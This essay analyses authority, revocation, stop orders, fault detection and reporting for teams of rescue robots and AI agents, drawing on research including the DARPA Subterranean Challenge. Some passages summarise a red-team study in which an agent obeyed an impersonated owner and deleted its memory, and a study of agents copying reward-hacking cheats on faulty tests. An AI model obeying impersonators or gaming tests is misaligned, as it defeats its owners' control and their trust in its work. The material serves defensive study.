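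Limiting the number of links in the chain doesn't solve this either. Ellison and colleagues considered such a limit but chose a yes-or-no setting for further delegation. They argued that nobody can predict how many links people will need, and that limiting the depth of the delegation tree doesn't control its width. *AGENTCAP* and Prakash both limit depth, with a default of three in Prakash's protocol. This at least keeps authority from passing through a long line of agents unknown to the operator.

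An operator can also let an agent use a permission without letting it pass that permission on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, suggests separate rules for which permissions each agent may grant, because an agent that is competent at a task may be a poor judge of whether another agent is. The operator could let the leader delegate searching to robots but allow only the post to grant permission to force doors.

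When a software agent tries to make a payment, the bank's computer can check its credential and reject the request. An ordinary door has no computer to check a robot's credential, so the robot has to check its own authority before opening it, preferably with a separate component that its planning software can't alter. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) recommends a similar separation for agents built on language models. It keeps the private keys in a secure module outside the text that the model processes, so that an attacker who inserts instructions into that text can't trick the model into revealing the keys.

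### Taking a permission back

Suppose the operator learns at one o'clock that someone has stolen the team leader's radio, which contains the leader's private key. The leader's credential is valid until four, but the operator wants to revoke it immediately.

The traditional tool for withdrawing authority is a revocation list, a signed list of credentials that people should no longer accept. Ellison and colleagues compare early versions to the printed books of bad cheque accounts that supermarkets once kept at the checkout. If an account wasn't in the book, the clerk took the cheque. A revoked credential still works anywhere the list hasn't reached, so an attacker can keep it working by blocking delivery of the list, without breaking any cryptography.

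In the flooded town, a revocation spreads no faster than a stop order, which takes about three hours on average to reach every robot if the river divides them. The thief can direct any robot that hasn't yet received the revocation. Robots that have received it should reject everything that depends on the leader's credential, even orders dated before the theft, because the thief can backdate new orders.

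*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a system for disaster zones and damaged networks in which every credential and revocation is a signed statement. A robot works out what is valid from the statements it holds. Two robots with the same statements always reach the same answer, but robots on opposite sides of a network partition may hold different statements. The party asking for access normally supplies the statements that support its request, and a thief will leave out the revocation of a stolen credential. The system therefore lets the checker add revocations it has collected from elsewhere, but this can't help a robot that hasn't received any.

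Most proposals for software agents need a network to withdraw authority. Subramanian and Sengupta write that revoking a token that services check purely offline is "extremely hard or even impossible". In their example, a user gives a travel agent program a budget of $5,000, and it gives $1,500 to a program that books flights. The user can stop both programs by revoking the first grant, because the airline's computer checks the chain of grants and finds that the first is no longer valid. They accept this reliance on a network because network access is now so common. *AGENTCAP* checks signatures offline but checks revocations at its gateway, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* would cancel tokens immediately along the whole chain if an agent behaved suspiciously. None of these methods can withdraw a permission from a robot that is out of contact.

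Expiry can withdraw authority offline, because the robot needs only its clock to check it. Ellison and colleagues ruled out wandering revocation lists for this reason. Under their rules, a credential that depends on a revocation list is valid only with a current list, so a robot without one must refuse the credential. The list then works like a lease, and they suggest that issuers set its length by asking how long they could tolerate people acting on a statement the issuer knows to be false.

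They also forbid a new list from taking effect before the old one expires, so that every checker reaches the same answer at the same time. Robots would do better to accept an early revocation as soon as it arrives. Some would then reject the thief's orders while others still obeyed them, but that is safer than having all of them obey until the old list expires.

When contact is rare, short-lived tokens often expire before they can be renewed. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest five-minute tokens as one alternative to checking revocations online. If a robot in the flooded town received fresh tokens at random times, on average every 20 minutes, it would hold a valid one only 22% of the time. Prakash prefers tokens that last under an hour to building a revocation system. Even a one-hour token would lapse by mistake about once every 54 minutes if each renewal took 40 minutes to reach the robot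 through a team leader.

As with leases, the operator can reduce this drawback by giving different powers different lifetimes. The leader might hold authority to direct searches until four o'clock, but have to renew the authority to force doors every hour. A thief who took the radio at one could then misdirect searches for up to three hours, but couldn't have doors forced after two. An honest leader who missed a renewal could keep directing searches.

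### Who may stop and who may restart

It makes sense to let more people stop the robots than restart them, because a mistaken stop wastes search time, while a mistaken restart could send robots in among rescue boats. Kuri's revocations are similarly one-way, since adding one can only remove authority.

Each resume has to name the stop it lifts, so designers also have to decide who may lift a stop. If only the person who issued the stop can lift it, robots could stay halted for the rest of the mission because a team leader's radio sank. If any operator can lift it, someone might restart the robots without knowing why they stopped. For example, if the leader halts every robot on Mill Street because a wall is about to collapse, the operator at the post may see only that the robots are idle. Including a short reason in the stop order, such as "unsafe building", takes a few bytes and lets the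 operator know what to check. The leader and those above the leader in the chain could then be allowed to lift the stop.

Operators may also disagree about other orders. If one allows robot 14 to force three doors and another forbids it to force any, the robot can obey both by leaving the doors alone. But if one sends it to Mill Street and the other to the station, it can't obey both. Giving each operator separate robots or a separate area prevents most of these conflicts. The operators also need to agree before the mission on who takes over if one loses contact, since robots that have split up can't settle it later.

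The most important orders can require several signatures. Ellison and colleagues describe a scheme in which an authorisation can depend on any K out of N named parties, and covers only what all K of them permitted. Suppose there are three operators, and each has an independent 5% chance of having had their key stolen. If an order needs one signature, the chance that a thief can forge it is about 14%. If it needs two, the chance falls to about 0.7%. It is reasonable to require one signature for a stop and two for a restart. The benefit depends on the thefts being independent, and largely disappears if all three operators keep their keys in the same place.

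Requiring two out of three signatures also prevents contradictory orders unless someone signs both, because any two pairs drawn from three people share at least one person. The operators don't have to be together to sign. One can sign at the post and another across the river, and passing robots can carry the signatures until the two are brought together. In the divided town this could take hours, during which the robots stay idle.

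### Should anyone be able to stop an agent?

A person about to be hurt by a robot should be able to stop it without a key. But if anyone can stop a search robot, pranksters and attackers can too, and the delay harms the people it is looking for.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that accepted orders from a stranger. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break language-model agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, belonged to a man named Chris. A researcher asked Ash for private information, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID didn't match and refused again.

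The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, using the same false name. Ash had no record of the earlier conversation in the new channel and accepted the researcher as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages. It followed instructions to shut down, delete the files containing its memory and settings, and give someone else administrative access.

This was one agent in one experiment, so it doesn't show how often such tricks succeed. Ash could read the permanent ID, and had used it minutes or hours earlier, but nothing forced it to check the ID every time. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, but note that this fix works on only one platform. A signature would work on any channel, provided that ordinary software checks it before the order reaches the language model, because a persuasive stranger might still fool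 a model that decides for itself whether the sender seems genuine.

The shutdown was the least harmful of the orders in this episode, so the episode doesn't rule out letting anyone stop an agent. Chris could have restarted an agent that had only stopped. Deleting the files destroyed Ash's records, and reassigning administrative access changed who could give Ash orders. An unsigned stop should therefore only stop the agent and leave its memory, keys and list of operators unchanged.

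In another episode from the same study, a researcher used guilt over a breach of privacy to pressure Ash, which agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users. When Chris, its owner, told it to stay, it complied at once. The researcher had put Ash out of service for a while, but Chris still had authority over it and could reverse this with a single message.

In the flooded town, the owner's message may take much longer to arrive, so the number of robots someone can stop should depend on how well they can prove who they are. Anyone standing beside a robot can press a button that halts only that robot. A team leader's signed message halts the team, and an operator's halts all 20 robots. Robots should relay only signed stop messages. Otherwise, an attacker could halt the whole search with one brief forged message, whereas halting it by jamming would require transmitting until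 the leases ran out.

A robot halted by its button also needs a way to restart. If it restarted by itself after a few minutes, it might injure a person still trapped against it. It could instead stay still and send a restart request to the post through the next robot that passes. Under the random-meeting model, the request and a signed reply would take about 40 minutes on average, while the other 19 robots kept searching.

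## How can agents recognise a faulty or hostile member of the group?

A valid credential shows who a robot is and what it may do, but not whether it is working properly. Robot 14 may hold a valid credential and still have a jammed wheel, a sensor that reports dry ground everywhere, or software that an intruder has broken into. The operator is usually out of reach, so only the other robots can notice the problem.

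### Why a robot can't be relied on to report its own failure

Robots can detect some of their own faults. Christensen, in *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, recorded sensor data from real robots before and after injecting faults, and trained neural networks to recognise the difference. But Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) point out in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* that a robot usually can't detect its own dead power supply or crashed computer, because such a fault also stops the software that would detect it. A hostile robot may detect its own fault and still report that it is working normally.

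One way for robots to recognise a failed neighbour is to watch for a regular flash of light. Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009), in *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, took the idea from fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing until it matches its neighbours. A robot that has broken down stops flashing, and its neighbours treat any missing flash as a fault. A robot that detects a less serious fault in itself can also stop flashing on purpose. In tests on real robots and in simulation, the groups detected failed members correctly and in good time. A group with simulated self-repair survived fairly high failure rates.

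A hostile robot could flash at the wrong times to disrupt the others' timing. *Byzantine Fireflies* presents algorithms that synchronise the working members anyway, provided they outnumber the disruptive ones, so a group of 20 could withstand nine. But flashing works only between robots that can see each other, and it shows only that a robot is running, so it would not expose a robot that flashes on time while forcing the wrong doors.

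### Comparing a robot with its neighbours

Tarapore and colleagues had robots watch how their neighbours move. Each robot describes a neighbour by six yes-or-no features, such as whether other robots are within 15 centimetres of it, whether it is moving, and whether it turns when others are near. An algorithm modelled on the immune system learns which combinations are common and treats rare ones as abnormal. The robots then vote on whether each neighbour is abnormal, and once a robot has collected more than five votes on a neighbour, it records the verdict and passes it on. Verdicts expire every ten seconds, so a robot judged abnormal can later be judged normal.

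The researchers simulated 20 small wheeled robots in an arena three metres square and gave one of them one of seven faults. They ran each fault 20 times with each of five group behaviours, including flocking and foraging. When all the robots were doing the same thing, the group recognised five of the seven faults an average of 89% of the time. It recognised obstacle sensors that always read zero 55% of the time, and faulty sensors of neighbours' positions 32% of the time. During foraging, that last figure fell to 1%, because the robots barely used those sensors and the fault changed nothing that others could see. In a flock, healthy robots moved out of the way of one that couldn't sense obstacles, which hid its fault.

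False alarms were rare in runs where all 20 robots were healthy, with the group judging them correctly 97% to 99% of the time. But healthy robots can still make up a large share of the suspects because they outnumber faulty ones. Suppose one robot in 20 is faulty, and the group flags it 89% of the time and each of the other 19 robots 2% of the time. About 30% of the flags would be on healthy robots.

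*Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) later tested the approach on physical robots. Another difficulty in the flooded town is that the robots are seldom close together. Under the random-meeting model, it would take about 37 minutes on average for six different robots to meet robot 14, and they would still have to combine their votes.

Comparing an agent with the majority also works only if the majority is healthy. *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) reports a method that performed well in simulation whatever the proportion of faulty robots.

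### When a healthy robot looks faulty

In two of Tarapore and colleagues' flocking runs, the group flagged healthy robots as faulty because they were slow to find the flock. Between one and five robots wandered for 40 to 120 seconds first, while the rest began flocking within 30 seconds. In a foraging test, removing the food source raised false alarms to about 3% while the robots adjusted. Lau (2012), in *Error Detection in Swarm Robotics*, argues that robots need to tell changes caused by faults from changes caused by their surroundings before they can work reliably outside the laboratory.

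A stop command causes the same confusion. The first robot to obey it is the only one of 20 that isn't searching, so it looks faulty. Under the random-meeting model, the robots that have obeyed remain in the minority for about 18 minutes. If their neighbours exclude them as faulty and ignore their messages, the stop order may not spread any further.

A stopped robot should therefore show its neighbours the signed order. They can check the signature, accept the halt as justified, and stop too. Other good reasons for stopping or turning back are harder to prove. A robot that turns back from deep water can report the depth, but a hostile robot can invent one, and a neighbour can't verify either report without going to look.

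### How many liars a group can withstand

A robot with a broken sensor usually gives everyone the same wrong reading, but a Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, including telling different peers different things. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors.

Suppose robot A tells robots B and C whether to enter a building together, the messages are unsigned, and one of the three may be lying. B hears "stay out" from A, but C reports that A said "enter". Either A gave contradictory orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which. B ought to follow A in case C is the liar, so B stays out. But C may have heard "enter" from A and a report of "stay out" from B, and by the same reasoning C goes in. If A was the liar, the two honest robots have done opposite things.

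A fourth robot solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said and follow the majority. If A lied, all three are honest and see the same set of reports. If one of the three is lying, the other two still outvote it. In general, a group with f liars and unsigned messages needs more than 3f members to guarantee agreement, so twenty robots can withstand at most six liars.

Signatures prevent C from misreporting what A said, and if A signs contradictory orders, B and C can expose A by comparing them. With signatures, honest robots can agree despite any number of liars, but only if every message arrives within a known time. Otherwise B can't rule out that a contradictory order is still on its way, and the group again needs more than 3f members to withstand f liars. It also can't wait for replies from all 20 robots, since the liars may stay silent. A group of 20 built to withstand six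 liars therefore has to decide after hearing from 14, but when the river splits the town, neither bank has more than ten robots, which is too few to decide.

### Getting a stop order past hostile robots

A stop order avoids this limit because the robots don't need to agree before they stop. The danger is that a hostile robot will accept the order and not pass it on. If up to f robots may do this, the operator needs f + 1 routes to each recipient, with no relaying robot on more than one of them. Each hostile robot can then block only one route, so at least one copy arrives. One copy is enough because the recipient can check the operator's signature.

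If orders were unsigned, f lying robots could deliver f matching forgeries. A robot would therefore have to wait for f + 1 matching copies by separate routes, and the operator would need 2f + 1 separate routes to be sure that f + 1 genuine copies arrived.

A group that stays connected needs many robots to maintain separate routes. Reaching the building one kilometre from the post takes a chain of nine relays. Guarding against one blocker would take two chains, or 18 relays, leaving only two of the 20 robots to search. With unsigned orders, it would take three chains, or 27 relays, which is more than the whole fleet.

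Robots that roam create separate routes for an order by meeting one another. If three of the 20 robots refuse to relay a signed order, the other 17 all receive it in about 40 minutes on average, compared with about 35 minutes for a fully honest group. These times assume that the first robot to take the order from the post is honest, so the post should keep giving the order to every robot that passes. A hostile robot can still disobey the order after receiving it.

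### Averaging without the extremes

Robots also share measurements, and a robot that reports false ones can do harm without blocking anything. Suppose robot 14 estimates the water in a street at 40 centimetres and its four neighbours report 38, 41, 43 and 300. The plain average is 92 centimetres, which would keep every robot out of a street it could safely enter.

Resilient consensus deals with this by discarding extreme values. If up to f of its neighbours may report false values, a robot drops up to f of the values above its own and up to f of those below, starting with the most extreme. It then averages the remaining values with its own estimate. With f = 1, robot 14 drops 300 and 38, and its new estimate is about 41. The robots repeat this step, and their estimates gradually converge.

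Discarding values can also lose information from honest robots. Suppose the robots on one bank of the river all estimate 40 centimetres, those on the other bank all estimate 60, and each robot has only one neighbour on the opposite bank. With f = 1, every robot discards the only value it receives from the other side, so the two groups never agree, even if every robot is honest.

Designers therefore need to measure how well the groups within a network are connected to one another. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its own group. Resilient consensus is sure to work if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest robot has more than f liars among its neighbours. Even if all 20 robots were within range of one another, the network would be only 10-robust, which is enough to tolerate four liars.

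### A shared ledger

Discarding extreme values fails if one robot can pose as several. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tried making it expensive to send false information in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. A blockchain is a list of records that every member of a network keeps a copy of. Members add records in blocks, each mathematically tied to the one before, so nobody can alter an old entry without being noticed. The list can also hold a program, called a smart contract, that every member runs with the same result.

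In one experiment, up to 24 small robots estimated how much of a floor was white (the true figure was 25%). Sending an estimate cost a robot 40 tokens. If the estimate was within 20 percentage points of the group's current figure, the robot got its tokens back, plus a share of those lost by robots whose estimates fell outside that range. Every robot also received a basic income, but the payments became steadily rarer, so a robot that kept sending outlying estimates ran out of tokens and could no longer take part.

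With nine of the 24 robots always reporting 0% white, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average would have been off by about nine. The group took longer to reach an estimate when more robots gave false reports. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them giving false reports, the median error stayed below three percentage points.

Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that these liars were unsophisticated, but they expect a liar that keeps its reports just inside the permitted range to have little effect while honest robots are in the majority. That seems optimistic. If nine of 24 robots always reported 20 percentage points above the group's latest figure, and every robot reported once per round, the estimate would drift from 25% to 37% without the liars losing a token. The researchers suggest hiding estimates until every robot has committed to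 one, so that liars can't tailor theirs to the others. No such measure helps if more than half the robots are hostile.

A ledger could also help an operator investigate afterwards, because any recovered robot holds the record of the whole group's messages. But maintaining the record takes radio capacity. In a simulation of 120 robots, each sent about five kilobytes a second while in contact with others, four times what the flooded town's slow link can carry, though a group of 20 would need less.

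A lasting partition can halt the ledger. To ensure that a majority supports the record, each robot may sign only one block in every ⌊N/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 20 robots, that is one block in 11. If the river leaves ten robots on each bank, each side can add at most ten blocks before no robot there is allowed to sign. If the split is 12 to eight, the larger side can carry on while the smaller one stalls. When the banks reconnect, the robots keep whichever version of the chain scores higher and drop the other side's blocks. Strobel and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit a split to gain a local majority. For example, seven hostile robots out of 20 would form a majority on the larger side if all seven were among its 12 robots.

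Their robots coped with many short partitions. With only eight robots in the full-size arena, most were disconnected most of the time, but the group still reached a shared estimate, although more slowly. For longer splits, the researchers suggest having robots gather, using drones to carry messages, or adopting ledgers that don't require every member to hold an identical copy. Until such ledgers are ready, a stop order should never have to wait for a ledger entry.

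Later research has extended the approach to map-making and to machine learning shared among robots. *A blockchain-based information market to incentivise cooperation in swarms of self-interested robots* (Van Calck, Pacheco and colleagues, 2023) considers swarms whose robots belong to different owners with competing interests. The robots buy and sell information through the ledger, which gives them an incentive to cooperate. Rescue teams from several agencies could face a similar problem if each trusted only its own robots.

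### What the group may do to a suspect

Ignoring a suspect's reports is the mildest response and the easiest to reverse. The token system does this automatically, but it can penalise honest robots. In one simulated run, two honest robots sent poor estimates early on, when they had seen little of the floor, and earned far fewer tokens than the other honest robots for the rest of the run.

Neighbours can go further and isolate the suspect by refusing to give it tasks or carry its messages. But a fully isolated robot would miss the operator's stop order. Its neighbours should therefore keep passing it signed stop orders and carrying its signed reports. They could still withhold its lease renewals, so that it stops when the lease expires, if its timer still works.

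The operator could also authorise the robots to stop a suspect by vote. If up to f robots may be hostile, the vote should require at least f + 1 accusers, so that liars alone can't stop an honest robot. With three hostile robots, that means four accusers. If the suspect is hostile and the other two protect it, it will meet four honest robots after about 26 minutes on average, and their accusations still have to be collected. A faulty robot would obey the vote, but a hostile one could ignore it. Honest accusers can also be wrong, especially if an attacker makes a healthy robot behave strangely, as in Sahoo's "denial of governance".

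Tarapore and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead a group to exclude capable robots. If exclusion were permanent, each mistake would shrink the search party. In one set of simulations in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, a robot returns to its original condition as soon as the others flag it, so false alarms do almost no harm. In the flooded town, however, someone might have to fetch the robot by boat. An exclusion based only on neighbours' suspicions should therefore expire unless new evidence supports it, and only an operator should be able to make it permanent.

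### When neighbours copy the misconduct

All of these methods assume that robots which see misconduct don't join in, but agents built on language models may. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether such agents pick up reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's grading instead of doing the task properly.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, while a dishonest one could write a program that returned the test's wrong answer. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

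Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One example was often enough, although the models differed:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

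Cheating is higher in the first column than among agents working alone, partly because the team instructions included a sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, that sentence alone raised cheating by single agents to 30 out of 68.

Copying on this scale would cause a detector that treats rare behaviour as abnormal to flag the honest members. If 94% of a 16-member team cheats, the detector would flag the only member that still follows the rule.

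Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheat. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the test.

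Warnings worked better if they came before the system accepted a cheat. When the record carried no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat cut this to 12 agents, and two warnings cut it to 2. In another experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

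Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Without warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% were cheating after three rounds. In these networks, the cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

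The experiments used 20,111 agents in total, but about 80% ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold elsewhere, because Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

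Search robots controlled by language models could learn to force doors without permission if their shared log lists another robot's forced door as a success. Robots that follow fixed rules have no tendency to imitate their neighbours. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and perhaps giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared log stops other agents from copying it. Robots could keep the evidence in a sealed report for the operator instead of the log that their peers read.

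## How do reports of trouble get back to people?

Suppose at 13:40 robot 7 is searching Station Road, out of contact with the post, and sees robot 14 force a door. The only credential robot 14 can show covers Mill Street. Robot 7 can stop passing lease renewals to robot 14, but the operator may want to stop robot 14 before its lease expires or send a boat to fetch it. The operator doesn't yet know anything is wrong.

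The best field evidence on how such reports reach people comes from the Subterranean Challenge, a competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2018 to 2021. Teams sent robots into mines, urban tunnels and caves, where radio signals soon fade. In the final, held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, mobile phones and heated mannequins that stood in for survivors. Only one person, the supervisor, could communicate with the robots. A team scored a point for an object only if news of it reached the supervisor, who then had to report its correct type and a location accurate to five metres to DARPA.

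### What a report should contain

| Part | Robot 7's report |
|---|---|
| What | Robot 14 forced a door; the only credential it showed covers Mill Street |
| Where | 12 Station Road, accurate to about five metres |
| When | 13:40 by robot 7's clock |
| Evidence | The fingerprint of a photograph that will follow |
| Action taken | Robot 7 has stopped passing lease renewals to robot 14 |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the photograph, so it would no longer match if anyone altered the picture. With an identifying number and robot 7's signature, the whole report fits in about 200 bytes. Robot 7 should report what it saw separately from what it concluded, because the operator may know of an innocent explanation, such as a new permission that robot 14 failed to show.

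Reported locations are often wrong at first, because robots indoors or underground lose track of their own position. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning team's partial remedy. Each report recorded where the object was relative to the robot and when the robot saw it, so the computer at the base could correct the location as its map improved.

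### What to send when contact lasts seconds

Over the town's slow radio link, the report is as quick to send as a stop order, but a 10-kilobyte thumbnail takes eight seconds and the full photograph takes more than an hour. Robot 7 should send the report first, then the thumbnail, and start on the photograph only if nothing more urgent is waiting.

In *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) describe a priority queue used by their University of Colorado team, MARBLE. The team gave each kind of message a priority number. The software cut messages into 1,400-byte fragments and sorted the fragments by priority, so that reports of finds went ahead of maps. With such a queue, an urgent report in the flooded town would wait a few seconds for the fragments already being sent, rather than an hour for the rest of a photograph.

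MARBLE's robots sent short messages without waiting for acknowledgements. Every second, each robot broadcast its full list of finds, along with those it had received from its neighbours, so even a brief contact could deliver everything. This works while the list is short, but fifty reports of 200 bytes would take eight seconds to send in the flooded town, so the most urgent should come first.

*ACHORD* (Saboia, Clark and colleagues, 2022) describes a different approach, which the team CoSTAR used. It separates time-sensitive data, such as the positions of robots about to collide, from mission-critical data, such as finds, which must arrive correctly even if that takes longer. Routine data, such as pieces of the map, must arrive in order but has no deadline. A robot keeps each find or piece of map in a queue until the receiver acknowledges it. When other robots carry robot 7's report, robot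 7 should keep its own copy until the operator acknowledges the report, because a robot carrying a copy may sink on the way.

Short summaries leave out whatever the robot's software failed to recognise. During the final, MARBLE used spare radio capacity to send one compressed camera image a second from its four-legged robots. Five of the team's 18 points came from objects that the supervisor spotted in these images after the robots' detectors had missed them. Robot 7 should therefore send ordinary pictures if it has contact time left after delivering its urgent reports.

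### Merging duplicates without losing witnesses

If robots 3 and 9 also see the forced door, the operator could receive three reports of the same event and several copies of each. Copies of a report share an identifying number, as copies of a stop order do, but separate reports of the same event are harder to match.

MARBLE's base computer merged reports of the same type of object if their locations were within three metres of each other, and placed the object at the average position. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Australian-led team CSIRO Data61 matched sightings on a map that all its robots shared. This spared the supervisor 27 duplicate reports in the final. A robot sent a new picture of a known object only if the robot had come at least a metre closer to it, and the supervisor could scroll through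 all the pictures of that object.

Merging reports by distance can hide a real event, since two survivors may lie within three metres of each other. It can also discard evidence. Independent reports against robot 14 from three robots are more convincing than a report from one, so the screen should show a single incident but keep all three signed reports accessible from it.

### How old the operator's picture is

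Engineers measure staleness by the age of information. If the newest report the operator holds about a robot describes its state at time u, then at time t its age is

A(t) = t − u.

*Taming Time-Varying Information Asymmetry in Fresh Status Acquisition* (2021) describes how the age of information rises steadily and drops at each update. It doesn't drop to zero if the update took time to arrive. If robot 7's report contains information from 13:40 and arrives at 13:58, the information is 18 minutes old on arrival, and it will be 30 minutes old at 14:10 if nothing newer has arrived.

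If 20 robots each pass the post at random once every 100 minutes on average, and report only on themselves, the operator's information about a given robot is 100 minutes old on average. If they also relay one another's latest status whenever they meet, the average falls to about 18 minutes, and the oldest of the 20 entries is about 34 minutes old on average.

Low age doesn't guarantee that the operator knows what matters. *Average Age of Changed Information in the Internet of Things* (2020) notes that age doesn't account for an update's content or what the receiver already knows. Robot 14 could keep its age low by sending "all well" every minute while it forced doors. Researchers have proposed alternatives that also measure whether the information has changed, or how far the receiver's information is from the truth. But the operator's computer can't calculate that error without the true state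 to compare against, so in the field it can only show age and leave the operator to allow for possible error.

### What happened in the Subterranean Challenge

CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied for first in the final scores with 23 points each, and MARBLE came third (DARPA, 2021). All three teams let robots explore while out of contact, but they got reports back in different ways.

| Team | Score | When robots went back to report | Published problems with reporting |
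|---|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | After exploring out of contact for a set time, from 5 to 13 minutes | A flood of gas reports; a robot stuck out of contact |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | When assigned a task called "return to synchronise" | 174 of 203 reports were false; one find didn't arrive in time |
| MARBLE | 18 | After three unreported finds, or five minutes with one pending | Three objects lost for lack of contact; three overlooked by a busy supervisor |

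CSIRO Data61's run shows why robots should carry one another's reports. One of its four-legged robots, Bingo, fell in the cave section after 22 minutes, out of contact with the base. Another, Bluey, briefly came within range and brought back part of Bingo's data. Bluey then returned to the cave and fell too, at about 40 minutes. In the final minutes, the supervisor drove a tracked robot, Bear, close enough to connect with Bluey, and the team's last scoring find got through with 25 seconds left. In a practice run the day before, Bingo had fallen after about eight minutes, and no robot had recovered its data in time.

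DARPA broke the tie in favour of the team whose last point came earlier. CERBERUS scored its last point with more than a minute left, so it won the $2 million first prize and CSIRO Data61 won the $1 million second prize.

CERBERUS's main risk was that a robot might not be able to return. In the final, a moving obstacle blocked one robot's path. Its recovery routine tried to make it retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that too. Only the supervisor could cancel the routine, but the robot was out of contact, and the supervisor didn't realise the robot was still working. It stayed there for the rest of the run. A second robot got stuck in the same way within radio range, and the supervisor freed it. A recovery routine that may run out of contact therefore needs its own time limit, after which the robot tries something else.

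Each team had only one scored run, and their robots and sensors differed, so the scores don't show which rule for returning is best. The team that covered the most ground didn't win, though sources disagree about which team that was. Carnegie Mellon University reports that its joint team, Explorer, covered more of the course than any other, but Explorer came fourth with 17 points. Kottege and colleagues say that CSIRO Data61 had the greatest map coverage.

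### Relays dropped along the way

Teams' robots also dropped small radio relays behind them to extend contact with the base. CERBERUS's robots carried eight but dropped only three. Tranzatto and colleagues explain that the supervisor was too busy to decide where to put them, and that the robots came back reliably enough without them. CSIRO Data61 had software to drop relays automatically but didn't use it in the competition, because a badly placed relay could block a narrow tunnel.

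CoSTAR automated the decision to drop a relay. Its robots tracked the signal quality of the weakest link on the route back to the base. When this fell below a threshold, the robot could backtrack to a better position before dropping a relay, and it favoured junctions and flat, dry ground. However, each relay added to the network reduces the available bandwidth.

A relay could also store messages. CSIRO Data61 put a small computer in each of its relays so that a relay at the edge of contact could hold data from a robot going deeper, but the team ran out of time to test this and didn't use it. In the flooded town, Robot 7 could leave its report in such a relay at a busy junction, and the next robot heading towards the post could collect it without the two having to meet.

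### Keep searching or go back?

Robot 7 can drive to the post, or keep searching and let its report spread through chance meetings. Like a stop receipt, the report then takes about 18 minutes to arrive on average. If the drive takes d minutes, going back delivers the news 18 − d minutes sooner but costs 2d minutes of searching, counting the journey both ways. Suppose each minute of delay does as much harm as losing c minutes of one robot's search time. Robot 7 should then go back if

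c × (18 − d) > 2d.

In the town divided by a river, a report from the opposite bank takes about 140 minutes, rather than 18, to reach the post by chance.

| Where robot 7 is | Average delay by chance | Delay if it drives back | Search time lost | Go back if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes from the post | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.8 |
| 10 minutes from the post | 18 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.5 |
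| 15 minutes from the post | 18 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 |
| Across the river, 40 minutes by a distant bridge | 140 minutes | 40 minutes | 80 minutes | 0.8 |

If a neighbour has a jammed wheel, a minute's delay does almost no harm, so robot 7 should keep searching. If robot 14 is forcing doors without permission, designers might set c at 5. Robot 7 should then go back if it is ten minutes away, but not if it is fifteen. The case for going back is slightly stronger than the averages suggest, because chance delivery takes more than half an hour about one time in eight. A robot that goes back can also collect the operator's reply, such as an order to stop robot 14, and carry it to where it is needed.

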